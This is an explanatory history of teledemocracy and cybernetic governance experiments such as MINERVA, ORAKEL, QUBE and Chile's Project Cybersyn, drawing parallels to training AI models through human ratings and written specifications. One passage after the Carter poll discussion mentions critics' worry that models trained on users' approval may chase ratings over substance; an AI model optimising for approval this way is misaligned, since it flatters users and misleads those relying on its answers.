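# Teledemocracy and cybernetic governance experiments, 1970s to 1990s, and what they teach about steering AI by public input

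## What were the teledemocracy and cybernetic governance experiments?

Teledemocracy and cybernetic governance are two overlapping ideas about how to run a society using communications technology. Between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, governments, broadcasters, cable companies and university researchers tested them in places including Santiago, Honolulu and Columbus, Ohio. Most trials gathered opinions by telephone, questionnaire or a box of buttons wired to the television, but Project Cybersyn in Chile gathered production figures from factories. The organisers mostly hoped that people in charge would learn sooner and more exactly what was happening among those they governed, and would adjust their decisions accordingly.

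Teledemocracy is the use of communications technology to carry political information and opinion between citizens and those who govern. This definition follows F. Christopher Arterton, a political scientist who studied thirteen American projects in the 1980s and saw teledemocracy as an aid to elected representatives, not a threat to them. Others wanted it to do much more. Christa Slaton recounts in *Televote* (1990) that the inventor R. Buckminster Fuller called for daily nationwide votes by television and computer. Slaton helped design several of the experiments in Hawaii and writes as a supporter of the idea.

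Cybernetic governance means running an organisation or a state as a feedback system that measures results, compares them with a goal and corrects course. The name comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in a 1948 book. The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied the idea to politics in *The Nerves of Government* (1963).

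### The feedback loop

A household thermostat shows how such a system works. A thermometer, the sensor, reads the room's temperature. The controller compares the reading with the dial setting, say 20°C, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. The temperature changes, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

Delay can stop this from working. Suppose each reading reaches the controller half an hour late, and the room warms by 4 degrees an hour with the heating on and cools by 4 with it off. When the room reaches 20, the heating stays on for another half-hour until the controller gets that reading, and the room warms to 22. The controller then turns the heating off, and the same delay lets the room cool to 18 before the heating comes back on. The temperature swings between 18 and 22 for as long as the system runs, even though the thermometer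 is accurate.

A badly placed sensor does a different kind of harm. If there is no delay but the thermometer sits beside the radiator, where the air is 3 degrees warmer than in the rest of the room, it reads a steady 20 while the people on the sofa sit in 17-degree air, and the system registers no error. This is arguably the worse fault for a government, because the swings caused by delay at least show up in the readings.

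Deutsch described government as the same kind of loop. In his model, as Benjamin Seibel (2012) describes it in *Berechnendes Regieren*, receptors bring in information about the world, and a decision centre compares the filtered information with memories of what worked before and issues instructions. The effects come back in through the receptors, so the state can check its own success. Deutsch held that a government that cannot learn will not survive for long, and that concentrating too much power in one place can make the receptors less sensitive. Unlike a thermostat, however, a state has no target set for it in advance. Political cybernetics had little practical effect in the West in the 1970s, which Seibel attributes largely to the lack of agreement about what happiness or prosperity was and how much of it to aim for.

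One way to set the dial is to ask people. Preference capture is recording what people want, by vote, dial, survey, rating or behaviour, in a form that can be counted. Aggregation is the rule that combines their preferences into one result, and the choice of rule matters. If three people want the room at 17, 18 and 25 degrees, the average is 20, which none of them asked for, and the middle value is 18. If the person who wanted 25 asks for 31 instead, the average rises to 22 but the middle value stays at 18.

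### Why it looked possible around 1970

Hopes of this kind are much older than the computer. Tiago Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, traces them to revolutionary France, where one philosopher thought the optical telegraph might let a whole republic govern itself. In 1919 the *San Francisco Chronicle* expected the telephone to revive the participatory spirit of ancient Athens.

By 1970 the equipment had changed. The number of cable television subscribers in the United States was growing by 20 to 25 per cent a year, according to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1972) in *Minerva*, and one forecast was that about half of American homes would have cable by 1980. Engineers were also learning to send signals such as shopping orders, burglar alarms and votes back along the cable from homes to the station. Touch-tone telephones sent each key press as an audible tone, so a caller could in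 principle answer a question without an operator.

Time-sharing let many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. An early use of computers to gather opinion involved the Delphi method, which came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting and see a summary of everyone's answers after each round. In 1970 Murray Turoff ran a computer version for the US President's Office of Emergency Preparedness. The media historian Eva Schauerte reports in *Von Delphi zum ORAKEL* (2019) that this version removed the weeks of waiting between rounds.

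Distrust of institutions motivated the experiments. Etzioni saw young people, minorities, the women's movements and working-class people all demanding participation, and he blamed one-way communication for alienating citizens and for producing decisions that they then resisted. *Citizen Information Systems*, an article in *Management Science*, proposed neighbourhood panels and warned of "turbulence or irrelevance" if participation did not widen. In Canada, the Canadian Computer/Communications Task Force published a background paper on cable television as a way for citizens to give feedback to government.

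### Two early designs

Etzioni's own answer was MINERVA, the Multiple Input Network for Evaluating Reactions, Votes and Attitudes, which he developed at the Center for Policy Research in New York with money from the National Science Foundation. It was an electronic town hall, a meeting in which a dispersed audience hears an issue presented and responds by telephone, keypad or computer. He insisted that people talk before they vote. To put a motion to the public without discussion, he argued, was to invite demagogues, and he gave Hitler's Germany and Napoleonic France as his examples. Since millions of people cannot hold one conversation, the design divides them:

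- Up to 30 people talk on an automatic conference call.
- Their delegates join a community of 300 to 2,000 people on two-way cable.
- Between 6,000 and 40,000 people follow a discussion on local radio or television and telephone in.
- A national network joins the communities together and adds up their votes.

On a day off work, a national broadcast might air at 10.30 am, followed by the conference calls from 11 to 1 and the community session at 2. Etzioni also sketched a telephone-only version in which each group of 30 people would send one delegate to the next level. Five levels would cover 30⁵, or 24.3 million people, and six would cover 729 million. Even on the newest switchboards of the time, callers could connect groups of no more than four by themselves, and groups of that size would need fourteen levels.

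Each participant would also see how the group was leaning. Etzioni preferred to show this vaguely, with a bar of light rather than an exact count, because a precise or early reading might discourage new ideas and minority views. He did not expect the full system before 1985, and his team's reported trials covered only the lowest level, with smaller groups than the plan called for. In 29 conference calls of nine people each, participants discussed social problems and then filled in a questionnaire. Of the 261 participants, 67 per cent said they could get the floor easily and 73 per cent thought their vote was a good indication of their position. These results are fair evidence that people can hold a meeting by telephone, but the calls did not test the harder question of whether a group's view would be preserved as it passed up through several layers of delegates.

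Helmut Krauch's ORAKEL, a German acronym for "organised representative articulation of critical development gaps", did go on air, on the public broadcasters WDR and SWF in 1971 and 1972. Krauch was one of the heads of the Heidelberg Study Group for Systems Research, which advised the West German government. His "political cybernetics" called for a continuous flow of information from the public to politicians and scientists, so that they could correct what they were doing. The first series dealt with environmental protection and the second, which opened on 30 December 1971, with television. Experts argued in the studio, and a panel of citizens representing a cross-section of society and a group of scientists with data to hand could interrupt them. Viewers gave their opinions by telephone, fax or letter. Students took the calls and transferred the answers to punched cards for the computer,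 and two analysts explained the results live.

The first broadcast drew nearly 3,000 calls, and the second series drew more than 6,000 on nine questions. The equipment could not keep up, so the debate had to stop for each round of calls, and Schauerte reports that some viewers who could not get through tried to force their way into the studio. About two-thirds of the participants wanted politicians to take ORAKEL's ratings into account, although people who take part in such a programme are likely to think well of it. Two politicians, Katharina Focke of the Social Democrats and Hanna-Renate Laurien of the Christian Democrats, debated whether the system threatened or benefited parliamentary democracy. Krauch repeatedly raised another weakness, the low participation of poorer citizens.

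### The main cases

MINERVA and ORAKEL belong to a longer series of experiments, most of them American. Slaton documents many of the civic projects, including Televote, which gave people information on an issue and time to think before they answered.

| Case | Place | Years | Sponsor | What people could do | Who received the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | New York | early 1970s | National Science Foundation | Discuss social problems on nine-person calls and vote | The research team |
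| ORAKEL | West Germany | 1971–72 | WDR and SWF, public broadcasters | Send in opinions during a live debate | Studio panel and viewers |
| Project Cybersyn | Chile | 1971–73 | State development corporation | Send production figures from factories by telex | Government managers |
| San Jose Televote | California | 1973–74 | National Science Foundation | Read about a school issue, then vote by telephone | School officials, parents' associations and the press |
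| Alternatives for Washington | Washington State | mid-1970s | Governor's office | Join conferences and answer questionnaires on the state's future | Governor's office |
| Berks Community Television | Reading, Pennsylvania | from 1976 | National Science Foundation at first | Question officials over two-way cable or by telephone | Mayor and city council |
| QUBE | Columbus, Ohio | 1977–84 | Warner's cable company | Press buttons on a home console | The cable studio and its audience |
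| Legislative Teleconference Network | Alaska | from 1977 | State legislature | Speak to committee hearings from local centres | Legislators |
| Hawaii Televotes | Hawaii | from 1978 | University of Hawaii | Read a brochure, discuss it, then answer by telephone | Convention delegates, legislators and the press |
| Alaska Television Town Meeting | Alaska | 1980 | State transport department | Vote by telephone or hand-held dial, or call in live | The department |
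| New Zealand Televote | New Zealand | 1981 | Commission for the Future | Weigh four possible futures for the country | The Commission |
| *America on the Line* | United States | 1992 | CBS News | Answer questions by telephone after a presidential address | The television audience |

### Where AI comes in

Developers of AI models now face a version of the same task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A second model learns from many of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The developer usually decides who rates the answers and what instructions they follow, so different raters or instructions could produce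 a model that behaves differently.

A model specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave, which its developer uses in training and evaluation. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. It may cover when a model should refuse a request or how it should handle a disputed political question, and people disagree about both. Whoever drafts the document settles those disagreements for every user of the model. In the thermostat analogy, raters supply the temperature readings and the specification sets the target temperature, but these roles overlap because a rating also reflects the rater's view of what the target should be.

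### Four questions for comparing the cases

Arterton judged the projects he studied on eleven criteria, including cost, duration and educational value. Four questions are enough to compare a cable console in Ohio with the training of a language model: who is heard, what they can say, how fast their input travels, and who must act on it.

Whose views are heard depends on how participants are selected. A self-selected poll, which anyone may answer, can give very different results from a random sample of the population. Organisers can also limit what people say through agenda control, the power to choose the questions and the possible answers. A caller given three options cannot report that all three miss the point. Etzioni recognised this problem and proposed that participants' votes could also shape the agenda.

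It matters how long people have to think and how long it takes for a result to be used in a decision. Etzioni's team estimated that ten polling units could collect answers from 10,000 people in ten seconds, but the design depended on hours of discussion beforehand.

The last question is about uptake, or whether those with authority to decide act on the public input they receive. Ted Becker, who worked with Slaton on the Hawaii Televotes, later distinguished sharply between citizens' discussion and their influence on decisions. *The Improbable Dream* (Becker and Ohlin, 2006) found plenty of discussion on the internet but very little influence. Peixoto describes the same gap in citizens' assemblies, where people chosen by lot study an issue, reason together and may even agree on recommendations, but governments often do not respond.

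## What happened when cable viewers could vote from home?

QUBE was a cable television system in Columbus, Ohio, whose subscribers could answer on-screen questions by pressing a button at home. The entertainment company Warner opened it in December 1977 and shut it down in January 1984. A presenter could ask a question and read out the result within seconds, without the pauses for telephone calls that had interrupted ORAKEL.

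According to *That '70s Interactive TV* (Tonn, 2018), Warner's chief executive, Steve Ross, got the idea for interactive cable from a television system with simple interactive features that he saw at the Otani Hotel in Tokyo in 1975, and Warner hired its maker, Pioneer, to develop a version for homes. Warner already owned a small cable network in Columbus, where companies often test new products because the city's population resembles that of the whole country.

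Subscribers voted mostly on entertainment. They could vote an act off a talent show or call the plays for a local football team. Brooks (1982), in *Wired up for tomorrow's world*, reported that the writers of a soap opera let viewers decide which of two men the heroine should leave. Market researchers showed viewers magazine covers and asked which ones they liked. The advertising featured politics heavily, though it filled only a small part of the schedule. MediaCommons' *Columbus, Ohio and QUBE* describes a promotional film in which Warner presented the system as a successor to the "great American town meeting".

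### From the button to the screen

Each home had a console with 18 buttons, wired to the television. Thirteen buttons selected among the 30 channels and the other five were for answering questions. A vote went like this:

1. A presenter asked a question, and the screen showed the possible answers with a button number beside each.
2. The words "touch now" appeared and viewers pressed a button. The console stored the last button pressed.
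3. A computer at the studio contacted every console in turn and collected the stored answers.
4. The computer added up the answers, and the percentages appeared on the screen.

Reports of how long the computer took to check every home range from six to ten seconds, and Time's *Cable TV* gives seven. Tonn gives the system's speed as 256 kilobits per second. At that speed, checking 30,000 homes in six seconds would allow about 50 bits per home, which is plenty for a channel number and a button number but only enough for about six typed letters.

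The computer counted one vote per console, so a couple who disagreed had one vote between them, and the studio could not tell who had cast it. When the journalist Les Brown visited QUBE households in Columbus, he heard repeatedly that the small children loved to push the response buttons, as he recalled in *Guilty of Innocence* (1982), an article in the television magazine *Channels*.

Because the computer could identify which home each answer came from, Warner could also send a programme to one district and count answers from that district alone. The company called this narrowcasting. It made QUBE more useful to a local council than an ordinary television station, whose signal covers a whole region.

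### A planning meeting in one suburb

In 1978 officials in Upper Arlington, an affluent suburb of Columbus, turned to QUBE after their long printed proposal to revive the older part of town drew little response. Warner's staff made a half-hour film about the plan and showed it more than 100 times in the days before a televised meeting, which was broadcast only to Upper Arlington. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people tuned in, according to an Associated Press report of that July, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Cable Television in 1979* file. They pressed buttons to answer questions on the screen, and about 60 per cent wanted a housing code, a set of minimum standards for the condition of buildings.

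This was a respectable audience for a discussion of planning rules. QUBE's general manager, Larry Wangberg, liked to compare participation in his polls with turnout at city hall, and the comparison favored QUBE. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tomorrow's TV* (1980), he said QUBE had worked on city planning with 11 communities.

The 60 per cent is harder to interpret, because only some of those who voted lived in the area under discussion. A homeowner there might have to pay for repairs under a housing code, while someone a mile away would get a tidier suburb at no cost, and the percentage combines both kinds of vote. QUBE could have helped by separating answers by district, but the council would still have had to decide how much weight to give the people most affected. The Associated Press reported what the viewers wanted but not what the council then did, so the meeting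 is better evidence that two-way cable could reach people than that it changed a decision.

Still, unlike the viewers who answered QUBE's most famous poll, Upper Arlington's residents had a chance to learn about the proposal before they voted and were answering a question their own council could settle.

### What did 61 per cent measure?

On 15 July 1979 President Jimmy Carter gave a televised speech about energy and what he called a crisis of confidence in America. NBC had sent the reporter Jack Perkins to Columbus and connected the network to QUBE's studio, and Warner had explained the procedure to subscribers. As soon as Carter finished, viewers in a reported 8,132 homes answered five questions, and within seconds Perkins was relaying the results to the nation.

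Dick Feagler's *Mork and Jimmy* (1979), a column in *Cleveland Magazine*, gives three of the five results:

| What viewers felt or expected | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood because of the speech | 61% optimistic | 18% pessimistic | 21% confused |
| Carter's ability to lead | 43% more confident | 33% not more confident | 24% not sure |
| Whether the country would pull together | 55% yes | 22% no | 19% not sure |

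The published figures for the last question add up to only 96 per cent.

These numbers measure how some viewers felt just after a speech. They don't show what viewers thought of Carter's energy policies, because none of the three questions covered them. Someone who liked the plan but doubted that Carter could carry it out had no button for that, and "confused" could have meant that the speech was muddled or that the viewer had mixed feelings. The question about confidence also relied on people to judge whether their own minds had changed. To measure a change, Warner would have needed to ask the same homes before and after the speech.

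It is also unclear whom the figure represented. If all 8,132 homes answered, 61 per cent is about 4,960 homes. The following year QUBE had about 30,000 subscribers out of roughly 100,000 households, so the optimistic majority was around 5 per cent of households in the area. The views of households that did not answer are unknown. Those that did had chosen to subscribe, to watch the president and to press a button, and a large number of answers does not correct for that selection.

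Subscribers also had to pay $11.95 a month for the basic service in 1980, after an installation fee of just under $20, and films and sport cost extra. A MediaCommons essay argues that the subscribers were mostly white, middle-class suburbanites who already had more than their share of political influence, and that QUBE therefore worked "not as a town square but a gated community". The essay bases this on general patterns of American suburban growth and cable coverage and gives no survey of subscribers, so the exact mix is uncertain, but there is little doubt about the direction of the bias. QUBE households were probably not representative of Columbus, even if Columbus was a typical American city.

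How much an unrepresentative sample matters depends on how the poll is used. A suburban council that usually hears from a few dozen people at a meeting still learns something from 2,000 more. NBC's audience had much less reason to care what those few thousand homes thought, except as a sign of national opinion, and the poll could not measure that.

Brown encountered an even worse poll in 1981. He was on a Cable News Network (CNN) programme to discuss an article in *Channels* about two-way cable and privacy when the hosts announced that they were connected to QUBE and would poll its viewers. As he remembered it, some 85 per cent had no worries about privacy. One of the hosts treated this as the public's answer to the article, and Brown's six-minute segment ended. Nobody said how many people had voted. It was around noon on a weekday, and viewers had 29 other channels to choose from. CNN and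 QUBE controlled the question and the count, and as cable businesses they had an interest in the result. Brown did not accuse them of faking it, but pointed out that viewers had no way to check.

Feagler was more worried about what instant results would do to presidents. He thought QUBE's audience had rated Carter's speech much as it would rate an episode of the comedy *Mork & Mindy*, and television executives already knew that ratings often have little to do with a programme's content. If enough homes had consoles, a president would have to choose between content and ratings, and Feagler expected him to choose ratings. Critics of AI models trained on users' approval have a similar worry.

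### What the system knew about its users

The computer had to monitor each household to count votes and send out bills. The Christian Science Monitor's *An invasion of privacy* (1981) lists what each scan recorded, including whether the set was on, which channel it was showing, which response button the household had last pressed and whether the equipment was intact. Homes that bought Warner's burglar alarm or energy management service also sent the computer data on people's comings and goings or the indoor temperature.

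A QUBE vote was not a secret ballot, because the computer received each answer together with the household's identity. Morris Beja, a professor of English whose family subscribed, told the Monitor that the surveys asked about premarital sex and capital punishment. He found the constant scanning "a little uncanny" but assumed that Warner would not misuse the answers, and he hoped that he would never be afraid to push the buttons. People who fear that someone is keeping their answers may give safer ones, so the lack of privacy could also make the polls less accurate.

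A criminal case soon tested Warner's discretion with viewing records. Police had arrested Dominic Suriano, the manager of a Columbus adult cinema, on obscenity charges for showing a film that QUBE had also shown. His lawyer, Laurence Sturtz, subpoenaed QUBE's viewing records to prove that the film did not offend community standards. After a legal dispute, Warner released the total number of buyers but not their names. Of 30,000 subscribers, 10,500 had paid to watch the film. The court acquitted Suriano of all charges on 24 June 1980.

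Tonn does not establish that the 35 per cent figure decided the verdict, but the case is still a notable example of preference capture. A poll on whether adult films were acceptable might have produced a very different number, because people can disapprove in public of what they buy in private. The buyers had not agreed to give evidence about community standards, but the billing system turned their film orders into data that a lawyer could use.

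Warner's privacy protections were voluntary. A former QUBE engineer told Tonn that the company combined the data every night and removed identifying details, except in the records it needed for billing. In November 1981 the Monitor quoted Gustave Hauser, the head of Warner's cable business, as calling privacy guidelines "possibly premature". The following month the company issued a code promising to keep information about individual subscribers confidential. Benjamin Barber, a political scientist at Rutgers University, noted in "The Second American Revolution" (*Channels*, 1982) that nobody had yet tested whether such promises were legally binding. By then American Express owned half of the company, and the Monitor's article had suggested that QUBE's data might interest its new parent.

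### Why Warner shut it down

An American cable company needed a franchise, a city's permission to lay cable and sell the service. In 1972 the Federal Communications Commission required new cable systems to be able to carry signals both ways, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1979. After that, the main pressure for two-way cable came from city councils choosing between rival bids. *The Blue Sky Dialectic* (Lytel, 1989), a history of interactive cable, shows that this suited Warner well, because it had a working two-way system to show visitors when many competitors had only plans. In 1980 Warner won franchises covering 1.1 million of the 1.6 million homes on offer.

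Warner then had to build what it had promised. It extended QUBE to Cincinnati, Pittsburgh, Houston, Dallas, Milwaukee and St Louis, and the cable business took on $700 million of debt. In 1982 Warner's video game company, Atari, had a disastrous year, and Warner could no longer easily cover the cable business's losses of $50 million a year. In January 1983 the cable business hired Drew Lewis, a former US transportation secretary, to turn it round. He cut its debt from $875 million to $500 million, largely by selling assets, including most of the big-city systems, and ended QUBE's interactive programmes. He told officials in Dallas that Warner had "just promised too much".

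QUBE accounted for a small part of the debt. Lytel puts its cost at $20 million. In 1980, a Warner vice-president put it at around $30 million and said that the Columbus system was a laboratory and would never make a profit. Most observers thought Warner built QUBE mainly to win city franchises, but Carol Davidge, who studied its history in detail, pointed out that Warner had funded it before the industry became optimistic about those franchises.

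The interactive programmes did little to justify their cost. By the time QUBE linked several cities, they ran for an hour and a half each weeknight, and Warner advertised them only on the channel that carried them. Equipment faults kept interrupting them. When the satellite link to a city failed, its viewers dropped out of the vote, and a former employee told Lytel that it was not uncommon for the screen to show 450 per cent of viewers agreeing with a statement. QUBE's head of programming later admitted that his team had copied existing television instead of inventing programmes that gave an audience something to do.

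The return wire from the home earned money through pay-per-view. Subscribers pressed a button to order a film or a boxing match, had three minutes to cancel, and then found the charge on their bill. In 1980 they spent an average of $6 to $9 on these orders, but nobody paid to answer a poll. Around the same time, cable companies discovered that customers would buy several film channels at once, which brought in money faster and needed no return wire. Trygve Myhren, who ran one of the country's two largest cable companies, concluded that two-way cable "costs you more than it gets you".

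Subscribers seem to have liked QUBE. About three-quarters of basic cable customers in Warner's cities took it, and a 1982 survey by the pollster Louis Harris found 86 per cent of subscribers satisfied. But QUBE also included films, sport and extra channels, so these figures cannot show how many people valued the chance to vote. The professor in the Beja household benefited mostly from better reception and rarely took part in the surveys, although his wife used the buttons more often.

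Lytel thinks the industry drew the wrong lesson. The five buttons allowed very limited interaction, and Pioneer's full keyboard, which would have let subscribers send text, never arrived. Companies then treated the failure of one overstretched firm as proof that nobody wanted two-way cable of any kind. His argument is persuasive about the causes of the closure, but it does not show that a keyboard would have paid for itself.

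QUBE's commercial failure is also weak evidence about its value to democracy. Warner would have had almost the same debts if it had polled perfect random samples and held long debates before every vote. Even if Warner had made large profits from QUBE, NBC would still have presented the reactions of a few thousand cable subscribers as a verdict on the president.

### Elshtain's objection and Barber's reply

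The political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain thought that instant polls would be bad for democracy even if they worked perfectly, because "a compilation of opinions does not make a civic culture." She first made the case in "Democracy and the QUBE Tube", an article in *The Nation* in August 1982, and returned to it ten years later, when the presidential candidate Ross Perot proposed to consult the country through electronic town halls. In *A Parody of True Democracy* (1992) she argued that democracy depends on people working out a position together by hearing objections, answering them, and sometimes changing their minds. A viewer who presses a button only reports a private opinion, which the computer adds to the others.

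Elshtain compared this to a crude economic theory in which the good of society is just the sum of what individuals want for themselves. If that were true, a government would need only a fast and accurate count of preferences. She believed that people can recognize some goods only by deliberating with one another. In *Democracy at Century's End* (1996), she wrote that citizens can come to know "a good in common that they cannot know alone". She also feared that instant votes would let majorities override unpopular minorities. Authoritarian governments have often used plebiscites, direct votes of the whole people on a given question, because they can display public support without allowing debate. A more representative sample would not resolve any of these objections.

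She objected to counting votes without any debate beforehand, and to the idea that pressing a button is as much a political act as serving on a school board or building a coalition. She would not extend the first objection to ordinary elections, which also add up choices that people make alone, because they follow campaigns in which parties and citizens have had months to criticise the options.

*Fifth Estate*, a radical Detroit newspaper, complained in QUBE's early days that viewers could choose only between options that somebody else had picked. This is agenda control, and it applied to every QUBE question. The newspaper also called QUBE "as phony as voting", a conclusion Elshtain did not share.

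Barber agreed with her about instant polls. In his *Channels* article, published some months before hers, he wrote that voting without debate did more to undermine democracy than to strengthen it. But like Etzioni, he thought the same wires could carry the debate, letting people across a large country exchange views and question experts before a formal vote. He cited the cable meetings in Reading, Pennsylvania. He thought Warner had so far used QUBE as a toy by choice, not because the technology was limited.

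Barber developed the idea in *Strong Democracy* (1984), where a footnote described criticism like Elshtain's as "Luddite". He proposed a Civic Communications Cooperative, a public body with the independence of the BBC, which would set guidelines for electronic town meetings and regulate all electronic voting. Neighbourhood assemblies would meet in person and connect to one another by cable, and a free information service would let every citizen look up the background to an issue. He accepted that such meetings would lose some of the intimacy of a town hall and be easier for elites to manipulate, but he thought it foolish to give up on them for that reason.

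Elshtain and Barber therefore disagreed more about television than about QUBE. Elshtain thought that watching television is a private experience in which people are treated as consumers, and that giving them a button to press does not change that. Barber thought that television's effect on people depends on who runs it and for what purpose.

The Carter and CNN polls fit Elshtain's description closely. Viewers reacted alone and immediately to questions they had no part in choosing, and broadcasters reported the total as the voice of the public. Upper Arlington supports Barber better, though he seems to have missed it, since he wrote in 1984 that QUBE had been used only for entertainment. Residents there had information in advance and a real decision to consider. But they could only answer the questions on the screen, and could not question an official or hear why a neighbour had voted the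 other way. Upper Arlington therefore fell short of the meeting Barber had in mind, and QUBE never properly tested his proposal.

Barber became less hopeful. In a preface to the 2003 edition of *Strong Democracy*, he wrote that the speed of digital media worked against deliberation, which has to be slow, and that instant internet polling tended toward "plebiscitary tyranny". He still thought the technology could serve democracy, but a handful of companies owned more and more of it and used it mainly to sell things.

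## How did Project Cybersyn try to steer Chile's economy, and how far did it get?

Project Cybersyn was the Chilean government's attempt to manage its nationalised industries with a telex network, one mainframe computer and a purpose-built control room. Work began in November 1971, and a military coup ended it in September 1973. Unlike QUBE, which a company owned and used to count opinions, Cybersyn tracked output, stocks and absences for a socialist state. Its designers hoped factory workers would eventually use it, but their only plan for asking the public anything was a separate scheme for approval meters in people's homes.

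Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 with about 37 per cent of the vote. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Eden Medina reports in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) that fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year were on the government's own list, and that workers sometimes seized factories against the president's wishes. The state development corporation, CORFO, had to run them all. The government appointed a manager, called an *interventor*, to each firm. The coalition's parties split these posts equally, even when a party had few competent candidates, and workers in some factories refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party.

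Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in CORFO, thought cybernetics could help. As a student he had worked for a consulting firm run by Stafford Beer, an Englishman who had spent two decades applying cybernetics to steelworks and other businesses. Flores wrote to Beer in July 1971. Beer arrived in Santiago on 4 November, and by the evening of 12 November he and Flores's small team had a plan that Allende had approved.

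Project Cybersyn mainly aimed to reduce delays in economic information. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer estimated that even the richest countries got a full picture of their economies about nine months late, so their governments were correcting problems that had already changed. Chile's statistics took about six months, and Beer proposed collecting figures every day.

He told the story in chapters added to the book's second edition, writing as a committed participant and saying he was no historian. Medina interviewed the Chilean engineers, read the project's letters, and later expanded her article into a book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Where the two accounts differ on how much of the system was working, she claims less and provides better documentation.

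### Beer's model of an organisation

Beer thought that every organisation that survives, whether a body, a company or a country, has to do the same five jobs. He called this the viable system model and numbered the jobs from the bottom. In a state textile company they would be:

- System 1: the mills, which make the cloth and mostly look after themselves.
- System 2: the channel that carries figures between the mills and up to the director of operations.
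- System 3: the director of operations, who keeps the mills running from day to day.
- System 4: a planning department, which studies the outside world and the company's future.
- System 5: the chief executive, who sets the company's direction.

Stafford Beer modeled Cybersyn on the human nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort but makes people aware of chest pain.

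The layers follow from the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances, which is why a thermostat that can only switch on a heater is useless in a heatwave. A minister cannot prepare a separate response for everything that might go wrong in several hundred factories, so the lower levels have to deal with most problems themselves, and the top should hear only about those they cannot fix.

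Beer also believed that the pattern repeats at every scale, from groups of workers through departments, plants, companies and industrial sectors to the government, each with five systems of its own. The team therefore planned to use the same charts and software at every level. When Beer sketched the model for Allende and drew the top box, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*", meaning the people. The remark moved Beer deeply, but Medina notes that Allende often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people, so it left unclear whether the people or the president would hold the top position.

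In practice, most state companies had nobody doing System 4's job. Beer's model describes how he wanted them to work, which Medina distinguishes from how they actually worked.

### One factory's daily figure

When a factory joined the system, engineers visited it, drew a flow chart of how materials moved through the building, and chose what to measure. At a cotton mill, they would probably have measured the stocks of raw cotton and finished cloth, and any process that could delay the others. Medina says the engineers picked about five measurements per factory, while Beer remembered ten or a dozen.

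For each measurement they also agree two reference values with the mill's management. Capability is what the mill could achieve now, with the machines and people it has, if everything went well. Potential (Beer's word was "potentiality") is what it could achieve if someone invested in it and removed its bottlenecks. Once the actual figure arrives each day, the computer can work out three indices:

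- productivity = actual ÷ capability
- latency = capability ÷ potential
- performance = productivity × latency, which is the same as actual ÷ potential

Suppose our mill makes 60 rolls of cloth a day but could make 80 with its current looms and 100 with better ones. A second mill also makes 60 rolls a day but is already running at full capacity.

| | Actual | Capability | Potential | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
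|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mill | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second mill | 60 | 60 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two mills have the same output and performance, but they need different help. The first could gain 20 rolls a day by fixing problems on the shop floor, while the second needs new looms. Because the indices are ratios, a manager can also compare a cotton mill with a cement works without knowing much about either.

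These measures could be manipulated because capability and potential are judgements, and the engineers agreed them with the people they were going to measure. If the first mill's manager persuaded them that 60 rolls was the most he could make, his productivity would rise from 0.75 to 1.00 without any increase in output. His performance would stay at 0.60, which might expose him unless he also persuaded them to lower the figure for potential. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of critical notes on Medina's book, warns that managers could falsify figures to hide problems or win easier targets. The notes add that Medina does not mention the issue, perhaps because Cybersyn never became important enough for anyone to bother cheating.

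The mill sends its figure to Santiago by telex, a typewriter-like machine that transmits text to other telex machines. Chile could not afford a computer for each factory, but it had telex machines. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's book, the national telecommunications company had 400 in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed. Microwave links built for tracking satellites carried the messages most of the length of the country, and radio covered the far south. The team called this network Cybernet. Although Beer described the system as working in real time, each firm could send data only once a day.

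### Telling a blip from a real change

At the national computing centre, ECOM, staff ran the mill's figure through a suite of programs called Cyberstride. The software used a sample of about sixty earlier values to check that the figure was plausible, then calculated the indices. The hard part was then deciding whether a change in an index meant anything.

The consultants at Arthur Andersen in London who wrote the first version had agreed on a statistical method with Beer when their project manager, Alan Dunsmuir, telephoned him about a new paper by two forecasters, Harrison and Stevens. The next day they replaced the agreed method with the one in the paper. The new method used Bayesian probability, which starts with the odds of each possible explanation and revises them as evidence arrives. The possible explanations were that nothing had changed, that the figure was a temporary blip, that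 the index had shifted to a new level, and that its trend had changed.

As a simplified example, suppose the mill's productivity is normally around 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one day it falls to 0.60. The cause could be a power cut that is already over or a loom that will stay broken for a month, and the day's figure fits both equally well. If four out of five such drops in the past were temporary, the odds are 4 to 1 that this one is too.

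The next day's figure is 0.62. A reading that low would be rare if the drop was a blip and productivity was back near 0.75, but ordinary if productivity had settled at 0.60. If readings follow a bell curve, 0.62 is about 27 times more likely under the second explanation, which turns odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a blip into odds of nearly 7 to 1 in favor of a lasting change. A reading of 0.74 would have put the odds at about 200 to 1 in favor of a blip. The real program also became more sensitive after a surprising figure, so that it could distinguish a blip from a lasting change sooner.

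The method was well ahead of ordinary management reporting at the time, but it depended on the mill sending a second figure. Without one, the computer would still have only the odds it calculated on Tuesday when Thursday came.

When Cyberstride detected a serious change, it issued what Beer called an algedonic signal, a sign of pain or pleasure that reports trouble without explaining it. The design sent this warning first to the mill's interventor alone, who would have a fixed time to fix the problem however he liked. If the index had not recovered by then, the staff would alert the committee for the textile sector. If the problem remained unsolved, it would go to CORFO's general management and finally to its senior directors.

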